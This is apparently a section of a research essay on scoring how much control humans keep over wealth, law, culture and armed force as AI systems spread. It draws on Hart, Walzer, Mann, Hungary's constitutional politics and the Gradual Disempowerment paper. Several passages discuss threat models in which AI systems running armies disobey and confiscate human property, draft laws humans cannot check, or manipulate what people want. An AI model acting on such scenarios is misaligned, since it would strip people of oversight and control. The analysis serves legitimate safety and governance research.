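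The two sides disagree less than it seems. Art's evidence and Baldwin's objections both concern how useful force is across many kinds of dispute, and on that question Baldwin and Kitchen have the stronger case. The argument about human control depends on a narrower claim about what happens once someone is willing to break the rules that give money and votes their power. Hobbes compared government to a card game in which, "when nothing else is turned up, clubs are trumps". Players can agree on another trump suit, as citizens do when they let elections settle who governs, but if that agreement fails, force decides the outcome.

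Kitchen's examples don't refute this narrower claim. Nuclear powers avoid fighting each other partly because each has enough force to do unacceptable damage to an attacker. A country with no weapons at all couldn't deter a nuclear power this way. His examples do suggest that extra force matters much less beyond a certain point, which can come well before equality.

### When soldiers can no longer refuse

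In nearly all this evidence, both sides are human. Protesters and soldiers speak the same language and may be related, and the human share of force stays at 1 whoever wins. In Case A, by contrast, AI systems hold most of the force and have no family ties to the protesters.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways human security forces keep a government dependent on its people. A government that treats its soldiers or the communities they come from too badly risks a coup, or soldiers standing aside while others overthrow it. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services. Automation weakens both checks. It also makes protest less effective, since a state with good enough surveillance might predict and stop unrest before it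 puts any pressure on the government.

Automation could take force away from people in two ways, and a profile of human shares shows only one. If AI systems command the armed forces, the human share of force falls, as in case A. If the machines obey one human ruler without question, the human share stays at 1.00, although almost everybody has lost the influence that Hume described. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may find such machines attractive because, if properly controlled, they don't build independent power bases or challenge authority out of conviction.

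Singh found that human coups often fail because soldiers have to guess what other soldiers will do. If copies of one AI system ran most of an army's units, each copy could probably predict the others well, and there might be no loyal faction left to retake the air base. If the system was trustworthy, the same uniformity could help humans by keeping the whole army loyal, since no rogue colonel could persuade half of it to rebel.

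Human soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and designers could try to preserve this check by training military AI systems to do the same. That would be worth having, but it would be less secure than a soldier's conscience because whoever controls the training could remove it with an update.

By late 2026 armed forces had automated much of the work of fighting. Software suggests targets, and some drones can complete an attack after losing contact with their operators. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, which people operated remotely. People still give the orders and fill most of the posts, so Hume's reply still mostly holds.

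Governments have agreed on little about keeping armed force under human control. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. After more than a decade of talks at the United Nations, no binding treaty covers autonomous weapons in general.

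Even a strict rule that a human must approve every strike would keep a person in command but not the thousands of people whose cooperation earlier rulers needed, any of whom might have refused. A ruler could find one loyal officer to approve strikes by ten thousand drones much more easily than ten thousand loyal soldiers.

### A threshold, a cap or a large weight

The claim that losing force outweighs everything else can take several forms, and the evidence gives the least support to the one that puts a large weight on force. A large weight raises the score for commanding an army even when that brings little else. Niger's rulers, for example, command an army but can't secure their own capital. A large weight also counts each extra unit of force equally, although enough force to deter an attack seems to provide most of the benefit.

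Capping the overall score at the human share of force is too strict. In most democracies, the people who own the wealth and make the laws carry no weapons, and they keep their wealth and authority because the armed forces obey them. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. A hard cap would put its citizens' control near zero, even though they still own their homes and elect their governments, with some help from police and friendly neighbouring countries.

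A threshold with a conditional cap does better. Above some level of force, humans can resist or deter an attempt to take everything else, and their other shares count in full. Below it, those shares count only to the extent that whoever holds the rest of the force can be trusted to leave them alone. Let $r$ be the probability that the AI systems running the armed forces keep respecting human property, law and speech even when they have a reason not to. With equal weights, the expected score below the threshold is

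$$S = \tfrac14\left[x_F + r\,(x_W + x_L + x_C)\right].$$

For profile A, this comes to $0.025 + 0.625r$. If obedience is certain ($r = 1$), A keeps its plain average of 0.65. A's score falls to 0.34 when $r = 0.5$ and to about 0.03 when $r = 0$. Assuming that B's 0.60 of force is above the threshold, B scores 0.60 whatever the value of $r$, so A is ahead only when $r$ is above 0.92. Armed groups may find it harder to take away people's beliefs than their property, but even if culture always counted in full, A would need $r$ to be above 0.88 to beat B.

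Nobody knows where the threshold lies. If attack is much easier than defence, as Byrnes argues, humans may need most of the force to be safe. But a small force that could threaten to destroy everything might deter a much larger one, so 0.10 of the right weapons could be enough. The threshold depends on what the weapons can do and how many of them humans hold, and an analyst would do better to give a range than a single figure.

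The AI systems would also have to keep obeying over time. Successful coups have happened in about 2 percent of country-years. If the AI systems in case A had the same chance each year of turning on humans, $r$ would be $0.98^4$, or about 0.92, after four years, and A would be behind B by the fifth year. With a risk of one in a thousand each year, A would stay ahead for about 83 years.

The 2 percent figure is a crude stand-in. It may overstate the danger in case A because it averages very safe countries with very unstable ones, and because soldiers who seize a government often leave most private property with its owners. It may also understate the danger, since it comes from human armies, where plotters have to persuade their comrades. Until someone can distinguish a risk of one in fifty from one in a thousand for armed forces run by AI systems, nobody can say whether humans in case A have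 most of the control or are about to lose nearly all of it.

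## Does losing the making of rules, or of beliefs, outweigh everything else?

Someone could argue that law matters even more than force, because armies and police usually take orders from people whom the law puts in charge. The law also determines who owns what and how anyone may change the rules, so whoever makes the rules can reassign every other share. In case A, where humans have 0.80 of the control over law, they could on this view pass a statute that puts the army back under human command.

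Some rules matter much more than others here. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). *Primary rules* tell people what they must or must not do. *Secondary rules* are about the primary rules. Hart imagines a society with only primary rules, such as bans on theft and violence. Its members could not settle doubts about what the rules were or change them on purpose, and nobody would have the authority to decide whether someone had broken one. Legal systems solve these problems with secondary rules:

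- *Rules of recognition* specify what counts as a valid rule, for example anything that parliament has enacted.
- *Rules of change* give people the power to make new rules and repeal old ones.
- *Rules of adjudication* give people the power to decide whether someone has broken a rule.

A simple count of laws would not capture this distinction. Suppose AI systems write 5 of every 100 new laws and humans write the other 95. By count, the human share is 0.95. But if those five laws cover elections, the appointment of judges and constitutional amendments, the AI systems can use them to decide who writes the rest.

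Hart adds that people use small law-making powers when they make a will, sign a contract or transfer property. Much wealth consists of such powers, and someone who controlled the rules of change could take them away without seizing any physical property.

### Two parliaments that changed the rules

Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 was a rule of change with hardly any limits. It let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. In the election that month, the Nazi party had won 43.9 percent of the vote and 288 of the 647 seats. Together with the 52 seats of its nationalist allies, it had a bare majority, but the Act needed two thirds of the deputies present. It passed by 444 votes to 94.

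The cabinet banned all other parties in July. In November voters could choose only a Nazi list, which took every seat. In August 1934 another law merged the presidency with the chancellorship, which made Hitler supreme commander of the armed forces, with the generals' support. Within 17 months, a party that most voters had not chosen had used its control over law to gain formal command of the armed forces.

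But force had helped to pass the Act. The government kept all 81 Communist deputies away, 26 Social Democrats were under arrest or in hiding, and Nazi storm troopers stood inside the chamber. If the 72 Catholic Centre Party deputies who voted for the Act had opposed it, it would still have had 372 of 538 votes, or 69 percent. With all 647 deputies present, those 372 votes would have been only 57 percent, short of the two-thirds required. The Nazis needed either the absences or the Centre's votes, and they had both. The Centre's deputies also voted under threat, so nobody can say how the vote would have gone without the violence.

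The Act's own limits turned out to be weak. Its text protected the Reichsrat, the chamber representing the German states, but the government abolished it in February 1934.

Hungary after 2010 is a cleaner test because the governing party did not need storm troopers. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in 2010 on a turnout of 64 percent, so about a third of eligible voters chose it. According to Public Seminar's *A Revolution in the Polling Booths* (2018), this gave it 68 percent of the seats. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two thirds of its members can change any law or clause of the constitution.

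Fidesz wrote a new constitution and new electoral rules. Under those rules, the opposition needed at least 6 percent more votes than Fidesz to win a bare majority of seats, according to The Nation's *Hungary and the End of Politics*. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 percent of the vote and 133 of 199 seats, exactly the number needed for a two-thirds majority. With its majority, Fidesz could also transfer other kinds of control. In 2021 parliament handed most state universities, along with their property, to foundations whose boards included government allies.

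Fidesz also tried to make these changes last. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele, 2012) observes that the party gave itself as much freedom to act as possible while restricting later governments. Fidesz's main tool was the "cardinal" law, which only a two-thirds majority can change. *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (Molnár, 2026) reports that Fidesz passed several hundred of these laws, on subjects including farmland and the central bank.

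Fidesz lost the April 2026 election to the opposition party Tisza, which won 141 of the 199 seats, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). Tisza then used the power to amend the constitution against Fidesz, which had relied on that power itself. One early amendment limits prime ministers to eight years in office and applies retroactively, so Orbán cannot return to the post, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. Tisza also wants a more proportional electoral system, so that no single party can again win a majority large enough to amend the constitution.

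Hungary supports part of the case for rule-making. For most of 16 years, a party with about half the votes could rearrange courts, elections and universities without using force, but it could not keep that power once enough voters turned against it. Hungary also shows a problem with measuring control over law as a share. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have lacked the two-thirds majority needed to change hundreds of the laws it had to govern under. If human control over law works like this, a rise from 0.66 to 0.67 may matter more than a rise from 0.40 to 0.60.

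### Law on paper

The main objection to giving rule-making the most weight is that a law has no effect if nobody enforces it, as Hobbes's remark about covenants without the sword suggests. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed a more precise version in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008). They distinguish *de jure* political power, which people get from laws and constitutions, from *de facto* power, which they get from money, weapons and the ability to organise. When a country becomes democratic, its citizens gain de jure power, but the old elite can respond by spending more on lobbying, bribery or private armies.

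A simplified version of their model shows how far this can go. Let $E$ be the elite's investment in de facto power and $\eta$ the advantage that democracy gives the citizens. The elite gets the economic policy it wants with probability $F(E-\eta)$. Winning is worth $G$ to the elite, and each unit of investment costs 1. The elite invests until one more unit would only just pay for itself:

$$G\,f(E-\eta) = 1,$$

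where $f$ is the slope of $F$. Only the difference between $E$ and $\eta$ appears in this condition. If a new constitution raises $\eta$ by 10, the elite therefore buys 10 more units of de facto power, and its chance of winning stays exactly the same. Acemoglu and Robinson call the result a "captured democracy": elections continue, but economic policy still favours the elite. The offset is only partial if each extra unit of power costs more than the last.

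Their main example is the American South after the Civil War. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying men the vote because of race, but white landowners kept control over Black workers through violence, fraud and local laws. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

A human share of 0.80 in law could matter little if AI systems could buy enough lobbying or intimidation to offset it. AI systems might be unusually good at this. In the model, a small elite can outspend a much larger population because each member of the elite gains more, while ordinary citizens are tempted to leave the effort to others. AI systems that act as one would have even less of this problem.

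But the South suggests that formal power over the law is worth something even to people who can manage without it. Louisiana's collapse in registration followed a new state constitution in 1898, which imposed literacy and property tests. White elites already had the money and the guns but still wanted the rules on their side, presumably because it is easier to have officials turn voters away every year than to terrorise them at every election.

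### Can force and law both come first?

People who think control over force matters most tend to treat law as a product of force. The *command theory* of law, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001), holds that laws are the commands of a sovereign who can make people obey by credibly threatening to punish them. The theory is out of fashion but still has defenders. *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign* argues that state coercion is part of the definition of law.

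Hart argues the reverse, that force depends on rules. A gunman can oblige someone to hand over their money, but the victim has no *obligation* to do so. Hart thinks the command theory describes only a gunman on a larger scale. In *Laws and Morals*, another chapter of the same book, he argues that a government cannot coerce anybody unless enough people accept its rules voluntarily. A general, for example, has power over an army largely because the soldiers accept the rules that give him his rank.

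Part of the same chapter supports the other side. Hart thinks organised punishment works because people are roughly equal in strength, so those who support the law can overpower those who break it. If some were vastly stronger, he argues, weaker people could only give in and bargain for whatever protection the stronger would offer. His example is international law, which for centuries covered only matters that powerful states did not consider vital. If AI systems became much stronger than humans, then by Hart's reasoning human law might shrink to cover only what the AI systems allowed.

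Whether force and law can both outweigh everything else depends on what "outweigh" means. Let profile D be profile A with the shares of force and law swapped:

| Domain | Human share in A | Human share in D |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Law | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Culture | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Force | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Humans have more control in D if even the smallest lead in force outweighs any lead elsewhere. They have more in A if the same is true of law, but nobody can consistently hold both views.

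The cap from force and law, $S = \min(\bar{x}, x_F, x_L)$, avoids the contradiction. It gives A and D the same score, 0.10, because it treats force and law as each necessary but not sufficient, without ranking one above the other.

But the cap conflicts with the opening argument for rule-making. If law-makers could reassign every other share, humans in case A would soon get their army back, and their low share of force would be no reason to cap the score. Anyone who wants both caps has to give up the claim that control over law is enough to recover everything else, and can say only that humans can't keep the rest for long without it.

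Even that weaker claim seems less certain for law than for force. Human soldiers in case D could refuse to enforce rules that AI systems had made, and soldiers who seize a government often suspend its constitution within a day. Humans in case A could pass a statute about the army, but it would work only if the AI systems that ran the army obeyed it. A and D therefore probably shouldn't tie, and losing control of law should cap the score less tightly than losing control of force. The main exception is a legal system so complicated that humans could overthrow it but would not know how to replace it.

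### When AI systems draft the law

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could drift towards case D without anybody taking law-making away from them. Politicians might keep voting on every bill but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and "what the law even is". In Hart's terms, humans would formally keep the power to change the rules, while AI systems decided in practice what the rules were. In a more extreme version, AI systems would draft and interpret law in ways that suit machines, and citizens couldn't follow it without AI help.

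Some governments have started to use AI in making rules. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The Financial Times reported that the government wanted AI to help write new laws and suggest changes to old ones, and expected this to make law-making 70 percent faster. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had used an AI tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. The tool looked for rules that statutes did not require, so that officials could remove them. One employee told the paper that it sometimes misread the text and wrongly judged that a rule went beyond the law.

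People still sign the results, so the nominal human share of law in both countries is close to 1. The effective share is harder to judge. How often officials accept an AI draft reveals little, because they would also accept a draft that did exactly what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether humans can understand it, but people struggled to understand tax codes long before AI. A better test would be whether officials could notice a bad rule and replace it themselves. Anyone who processes more than a hundred sections of regulation each working day will probably miss some errors. For now, though, the same departments employ people who could do the work by hand, so their governments could take back the task they have delegated.

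### Who decides what people want

Officials who can rewrite a law will do so only if they want a different one. This is a reason to rank control over culture above control over both law and force. The sociologist Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), describes three dimensions of power: winning open disagreements, keeping a matter off the agenda, and shaping what others want so that no disagreement arises. Lukes thinks the last may be the greatest power of all. Kitchen summarises it as leaving people unable or unwilling to conceive of alternatives.

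One of Lukes's examples comes from Matthew Crenson's study of two polluted steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed air-pollution controls in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power discouraged people from raising the issue, although the company did very little. Lukes infers that the company had power over the residents, since people would presumably prefer not to be poisoned. The example doesn't fully support his general claim, because the residents of Gary may have wanted clean air but thought it hopeless to ask.

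With AI, the worry is that humans could keep every nominal share, still owning the companies, commanding the armies and passing the laws, but use these powers for ends that AI systems had given them. This is a bigger problem for a score than one low number. Control is defined in terms of what a group *wants*, so if someone else decides what humans want, every share becomes doubtful at once.

Profile C, in which humans hold only 0.05 of culture but most of everything else, shows how much this could matter. With equal weights, losing all control over culture can lower the average by at most 0.25. Now let $m$ be the fraction of human decisions about wealth, force and law that follow wants AI systems have deliberately produced for their own purposes. If those decisions don't count as human control, C's score is

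$$S_C = \tfrac14\left[(1-m)(0.90+0.80+0.80)+0.05\right] = 0.6375 - 0.625m.$$

At $m = 0.5$ the score is about 0.33. If AI systems shape nobody's wants in case B, case C scores lower than B whenever $m$ is above 0.06.

We cannot infer $m$ from the share of culture. AI systems could write nearly every song and news report without pushing people towards anything, or write very little and be highly persuasive when it mattered. Using effective rather than nominal shares doesn't solve this, because effective shares account only for opposition, and nobody needs to oppose people who already want what is convenient. Elections, purchases and opinion surveys would all suggest that humans were in charge and content.

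An obvious reply is that every preference has outside causes. Parents, teachers, priests and advertisers shape what people want, and nobody chooses the culture they grow up in. Kulveit and colleagues concede this in a footnote, noting that many past cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If any outside influence cancelled control, humans would have had no control even before computers existed.

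The reply defeats the crude version of the worry, but some influences still seem to take control away while others don't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that we can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is useful, but it wouldn't show whether people control their beliefs, since they could live very well with beliefs that somebody else had picked for them.

A better test might be whether people would still want something after learning how they came to want it. Someone whose parents taught them to love books can find out how their parents did it and go on reading. Someone who opposes all limits on AI might feel differently after learning that a chatbot had spent two years steering them towards that opinion. The test fails in the most extreme case, because a skilled enough manipulator could also shape how people react to the discovery.

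The source of an influence also matters when the group is all of humanity. When parents shape their children's values, one human's control over another may grow, but humanity as a whole loses no control. It does lose some if AI systems shape those values for their own ends. The two cases are hard to separate in practice because human-run companies train AI systems on human writing.

There is little evidence that anyone can control people's wants thoroughly enough to make the other shares meaningless. Fidesz's allies ran much of Hungary's news media for most of Orbán's time in office, and voters still removed him in 2026. Halmai, in *The decline of liberal democracy in Europe's midst*, argues from the Hungarian case that democratic culture protects the rule of law better than formal legality does. If he is right, culture matters a great deal, but the election suggests that a party's allies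 can own the newspapers without controlling the culture.

AI systems might succeed where party newspapers failed, because they can talk to each person privately and adjust to the answers. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that ideas have always needed humans to spread them, so a belief that badly harmed its holders tended to die out along with their communities. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief however much it harmed the humans who adopted it.

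## How control in one domain becomes control in another

The arguments for putting force, law or culture first all depend on how control in one domain becomes control in another. Today's shares contain no information about that, so the same four shares can lead to different futures. In one version of case A, human owners refuse to pay for fuel and spare parts until the AI systems give back part of the army. In another, the AI systems that run the army seize the owners' property. Any aggregation rule gives both versions the same score, because both start from the same shares.

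### Goods that command other goods

The political philosopher Michael Walzer made the conversion of one good into others central to his theory of justice in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He calls a good *dominant* if people who have it can get many other goods just because they have it. His main modern example is money, which can buy a better education, recognition and political power. In other societies the dominant good has been noble birth, land, divine grace or state power. *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* (Knoll, 2019) reads *Spheres of Justice* as a defence of freedom from domination.

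Dominance is different from *monopoly*, in which one person or group holds a good against all rivals. In case A, humans have close to a monopoly of wealth, with a share of 0.90. But if money can't buy an army, a favourable law or an audience, wealth isn't dominant, and humans' share of it gives them little control over anything else.

Many egalitarians would spread the dominant good more evenly, but Walzer prefers to stop people from using it to get other goods. He would do this through *blocked exchanges*, which are limits on what money may buy, and he calls the result *complex equality*. A politician outranks her neighbour in politics, but if her office gets her no better medical care and no better school for her children, the two are not unequal in general. Blocked exchanges would likewise keep a loss of human control in one domain from spreading to others, so AI systems could run the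 armies in case A without gaining control of wealth, law or culture as a result.

Walzer relies on political power to enforce the blocks, but he admits that it can also invade the other spheres. Knoll criticizes him for never explaining how to stop office holders from using it that way. Case A has the same problem, because any law against confiscation would depend on the obedience of the AI systems that run the armies.

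Waldron (1995) argues in *Money and Complex Equality* that Walzer is wrong to sort goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money. That dispute is about which purchases are wrong, but a measure of control depends more on which purchases happen. If everyone evades a ban on bribing legislators, the ban doesn't stop money from buying influence over law.

### Why no domain always comes first

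Michael Mann's four sources of power (ideological, economic, military and political) resemble the four domains of human control. In *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann argues that each source is partly independent of the others and that none can determine a society's structure alone. He thinks the most effective power combines different forms. Armies and states, for example, mostly work by command, while markets and ideologies spread without anyone giving orders. In *Response to the critics* (2016) he calls the sources "orthogonal", meaning that each develops by its own logic even though they are often entangled.

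Mann thinks the relative importance of the four sources changes over time. In the *Introduction* (2013) to his second volume, he says that economic and military power did most to shape Western societies in the eighteenth century. According to Schroeder's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Mann, political power mattered more after the Napoleonic Wars. Mann's *Conclusion* (2013) to his fourth volume partly attributes a decline in usable military power after 1945 to nuclear weapons. If Mann is right, a set of weights that suited 1750 would have needed to change by 1850 and again by 1950.

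New technology or tactics can quickly change how control in one domain becomes control in another. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* takes an example from Mann's history of Europe. Medieval nobles could hold their land with their own mounted warriors and had little need for a state. Between 1302 and 1315, disciplined infantry with spears beat such horsemen in a series of battles, and nobles increasingly turned to kings for standing armies of foot soldiers. Merchants, who wanted protection and new markets, lent kings the money to enlarge those armies. Later, artillery could destroy a noble's castle. States then needed large armies to survive, and only states with the support of lords and merchants could afford them.

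Institutions also seem to matter. Domhoff contrasts Europe, where weak states let merchants become unusually independent, with China, where he thinks the state controlled trade and religion. A comparison this broad can't be right for every period, but it shows how merchants with equal shares of the wealth could have had very different chances of turning it into political power.

Domhoff also says that any kind of power can be turned into any other, and he compares power to energy. Conversion can be possible without being easy, so this need not contradict Baldwin's view that political resources are poorly fungible. Physicists can add heat to motion because the total stays the same when one turns into the other. If converting wealth into force, or force into wealth, also preserved some total, that total would be a natural score for human control.

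### When one domain protects another

The domains can also protect one another. States regulate markets, and voters with strong convictions can hold states to account, so humans who lost one domain might use the others to win it back. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between such systems is "agnostic to human values". For decades, the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. States have seized people's property and used their control over information to justify it. Humans who control the law can limit what AI-run companies do, but if those companies gain enough wealth, they can use it to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't expect a loss of human influence to stay in one system, even if the systems deteriorate at different speeds.

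They also argue that using one system to protect another can shift the burden onto the protecting system. Suppose humans hold 0.40 of all wealth, which they earn or own without help from the state. Automation cuts this to 0.10, and the state makes up the difference with payments worth 0.30. The human share of wealth is still 0.40, so no score has changed. But if humans later lost control over law and the payments stopped, they would be left with 0.10. Before automation, the other 0.30 did not depend on state payments, so they would not have lost it this way.

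The payments could also make people more likely to lose control over law. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative. A government that taxes AI systems and supports its citizens needs much less from them, even though they depend on it much more. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments can use the money to keep elites and the military loyal. Their citizens, who pay little tax, engage less in politics. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. Perhaps it is safer for the state to support its citizens if they already have firm control over it.

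Protecting culture from AI creates a similar problem. A state that regulates AI-made media to protect people's beliefs gains power over what its citizens read and watch. If citizens get more direct control over the state to keep it from abusing this power, any AI system that can shape their opinions also gains more influence over the state.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes "firewalls" between the economy, politics and culture, which closely resemble Walzer's blocked exchanges. They include controls on capital flows, limits on corporate political speech and self-governing cultural institutions. The proposal comes with a model of $C$, the capacity of human institutions to contest AI decisions:

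$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - 0.08\,D_t - 0.09\,u_t).$$

Here $D$ is the fraction of decisions that humans delegate, and $u$ is 1 in years when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. With full delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17 percent a year and halves in less than four years. Sahoo says institutions that start with enough capacity can hold delegation back, while weaker ones slide into delegating everything. However, the equation has no term for regaining capacity, so it assumes that losses are permanent and can't be evidence that they are. The two rates come from studies of topics such as outsourcing and fading skills, not from governments that use AI.

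### An average that is exactly right

An invented example with only two domains shows how much the rates of conversion matter. Let $w$ be the human share of wealth and $f$ the human share of force. Each year wealth moves 30 percent of the way towards force, because armed groups tax and confiscate. Force moves 10 percent of the way towards wealth, because owners pay for soldiers and weapons:

$$w' = 0.7w + 0.3f,$$

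$$f' = 0.9f + 0.1w.$$

Humans start with profile A's shares, 0.90 of wealth and 0.10 of force. After one year they have 0.66 and 0.18, and after two years about 0.52 and 0.23. The gap between the shares shrinks by 40 percent a year, and both settle at 0.30.

A weighted average predicts this result exactly. Give wealth a weight of 0.25 and force a weight of 0.75, and compute next year's score:

$$0.25(0.7w + 0.3f) + 0.75(0.1w + 0.9f) = 0.25w + 0.75f.$$

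The score stays constant as the two shares change, just as total energy stays constant when heat turns into motion. Calculated from the starting shares, the score is $0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.30$. Once the two shares are equal, each must equal the score, so both end at 0.30.

These weights follow from the two rates of conversion, rather than being chosen by experts or citizen assemblies. If control over wealth moves towards control over force at rate $a$, and control over force moves towards control over wealth at rate $b$, the weight of wealth is $b/(a+b)$ and the weight of force is $a/(a+b)$. A domain gets a large weight when the other domain follows it quickly and it follows the other slowly.

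Different rates send profile A to very different places. Profile B stays at 0.60 throughout, because its two shares start out equal.

| Rate at which wealth follows force | Rate at which force follows wealth | Weight of wealth | Where A ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.90 of wealth, 0.10 of force |

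A ends above B only if force follows wealth more than 5/3 times as fast as wealth follows force. In the third row, armies can take wealth but can't be bought with it, which could be what someone has in mind when they think force outweighs everything else. The last row is Walzer's ideal of fully blocked exchanges, where control in one domain can't be converted into control in another. The weights for a single score would then have to come from something other than conversion.

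Even when the rates are known, the weights depend on how far ahead someone is looking. With the original rates, today's wealth has a weight of 0.70 in predicting next year's wealth, but only about 0.31 in predicting wealth five years from now. Two people who agree on every fact about conversion could therefore choose different weights if one is planning for next year and the other for the next generation.

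### A small difference in force

Under a different rule, the shares of force stay fixed, and each year the side with more than half of the force takes a tenth of the other side's wealth. Humans again start with 0.90 of the wealth.

If humans hold 0.51 of the force, the AI systems' 0.10 of the wealth shrinks to $0.10 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.03, after ten years, and humans have 0.97. If humans hold 0.49, their own wealth shrinks to $0.90 \times 0.9^{10}$, or 0.31. No weighted average of the starting shares reflects the size of this difference. The two starting points differ by 0.02 in force and not at all in wealth, so their scores can differ by at most 0.02, even if force has all the weight. A rise in the human share of force from 0.51 to 1.00 would raise any score that gives force some weight, but it would not change the outcome.

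Adding things up isn't the mistake here. Let $m$ be 1 if humans hold more than half of the force and 0 if they hold less. Human wealth after ten years is then

$$0.35w + 0.65m,$$

which is a weighted average again, but of the share of wealth and the answer to a yes-or-no question. The weight of $m$ grows with time and passes one half in the seventh year. From then on, humans with a bare majority of the force and no wealth at the start are richer than humans who started with all the wealth and just under half of the force. Before that, a large enough lead in wealth can still make up for the missing majority. So the claim that force outweighs wealth is false in this example for the first six years and true afterwards.

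A further change to the example calls for multiplication instead. Suppose AI systems with most of the force confiscate human property, but humans with most of the force leave AI-owned property alone. Humans who start with 0.90 of the wealth then have 0.90 after ten years if they hold most of the force and 0.31 if they don't. Their starting share is multiplied by 1 or by 0.35, because force affects how much each unit of wealth is worth.

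The right aggregation rule therefore depends on how control in one domain converts into control in another, which is an empirical question. People who debate averages and weakest links without discussing conversion are choosing a formula before they know what it should describe. A threshold also makes measurement much harder. If analysts know only that humans hold between 0.45 and 0.55 of the force, gradual conversion at the original rates would put the final shares between about 0.56 and 0.64. Under the rule that the stronger side takes a tenth, the same uncertainty would leave analysts unable to tell whether the final shares would be 0.97 or 0.31.

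### What history could show

To estimate rates of conversion, researchers would need to follow groups such as social classes, parties or ethnic groups over many years and record their shares of wealth, force, law and culture. They could then check whether groups that started with equal wealth but different shares of force differed in wealth a few years later. Later wealth should rise steadily with the share of force if conversion is gradual, or jump once that share reaches a certain level if there is a threshold.

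Simple correlations would mislead, because an industrial boom could make a group both richer and better armed without either causing the other. Cases in which chance or an outside event changed only one domain would be more informative:

- Some coups succeed narrowly and others fail narrowly. Researchers could compare what happened to the property of the plotters and their opponents in the two groups, to see how fast force becomes wealth.
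- Some parties barely reach the majority they need to amend a constitution, as Fidesz did in 2014, and others barely miss it. Comparing the two would show how much control over universities, courts and media depends on the last few seats.
- An oil discovery gives a government a new income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. What happens afterwards to elections and civil liberties would help to test the argument about shifted burdens.
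- The infantry victories of the early fourteenth century suddenly made mounted nobles weaker. Regional records of landownership could show whether nobles lost land where infantry spread first.

Control of wealth may also not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Its land remained valuable, but factories and railways grew faster. If the example is a good guide, humans could own 0.90 of today's wealth and still be in a weak position, because their share might be mostly houses and farmland while AI systems owned the data centres.

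All these cases involve humans on both sides, and the history of infantry and nuclear weapons suggests that new technology can change the rates within decades. Estimates from these cases would therefore give a plausible range rather than a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track the part AI systems play in lobbying and financial regulation, two ways of turning wealth into law. This could provide evidence about AI itself fairly soon, because researchers could compare what AI-run and human-run campaigns achieve with the same money.

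Thresholds will be the hardest to find, because few societies come close to one and even fewer cross it and return. A country whose army has obeyed civilians for two hundred years, for example, has no records from that period of how wealth and law change when soldiers stop obeying.

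## Alternatives to a single score

The weights in any score will be partly guesswork until researchers measure how control over wealth turns into control over force or law. But researchers can measure human control without calculating a total, and several have proposed ways to do so.

### Publishing the shares

The simplest alternative is to publish the profile without combining its scores into one number. Readers of profile A would see that humans had lost control of the army, which an average of 0.65 does not show.

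International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, already scores 174 countries separately on representation, rights, the rule of law and participation. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) explains that the organisation does not combine the four scores into what it calls a "mash-up" index, partly because it thinks countries can achieve democracy in different ways. The organisation also publishes margins of error for almost every score, so that users can tell whether a change between years is likely to be real.

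International IDEA still has to combine unlike things. It computes the four scores from 155 indicators, and within representation alone it has to decide how much weight to give honest elections relative to an effective parliament. Anyone who published a human share of law would face the same kind of choice. A profile needs weights only within each score, where the things being combined are more alike.

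Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that could go into a profile of human control:

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; a separate AI share of GDP; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; the amount AI systems spend without supervision; the division of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
| Culture | The fraction of widely consumed content that humans mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are; changes in how culture spreads |
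| State | The role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces; the complexity of legislation; how far elections and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

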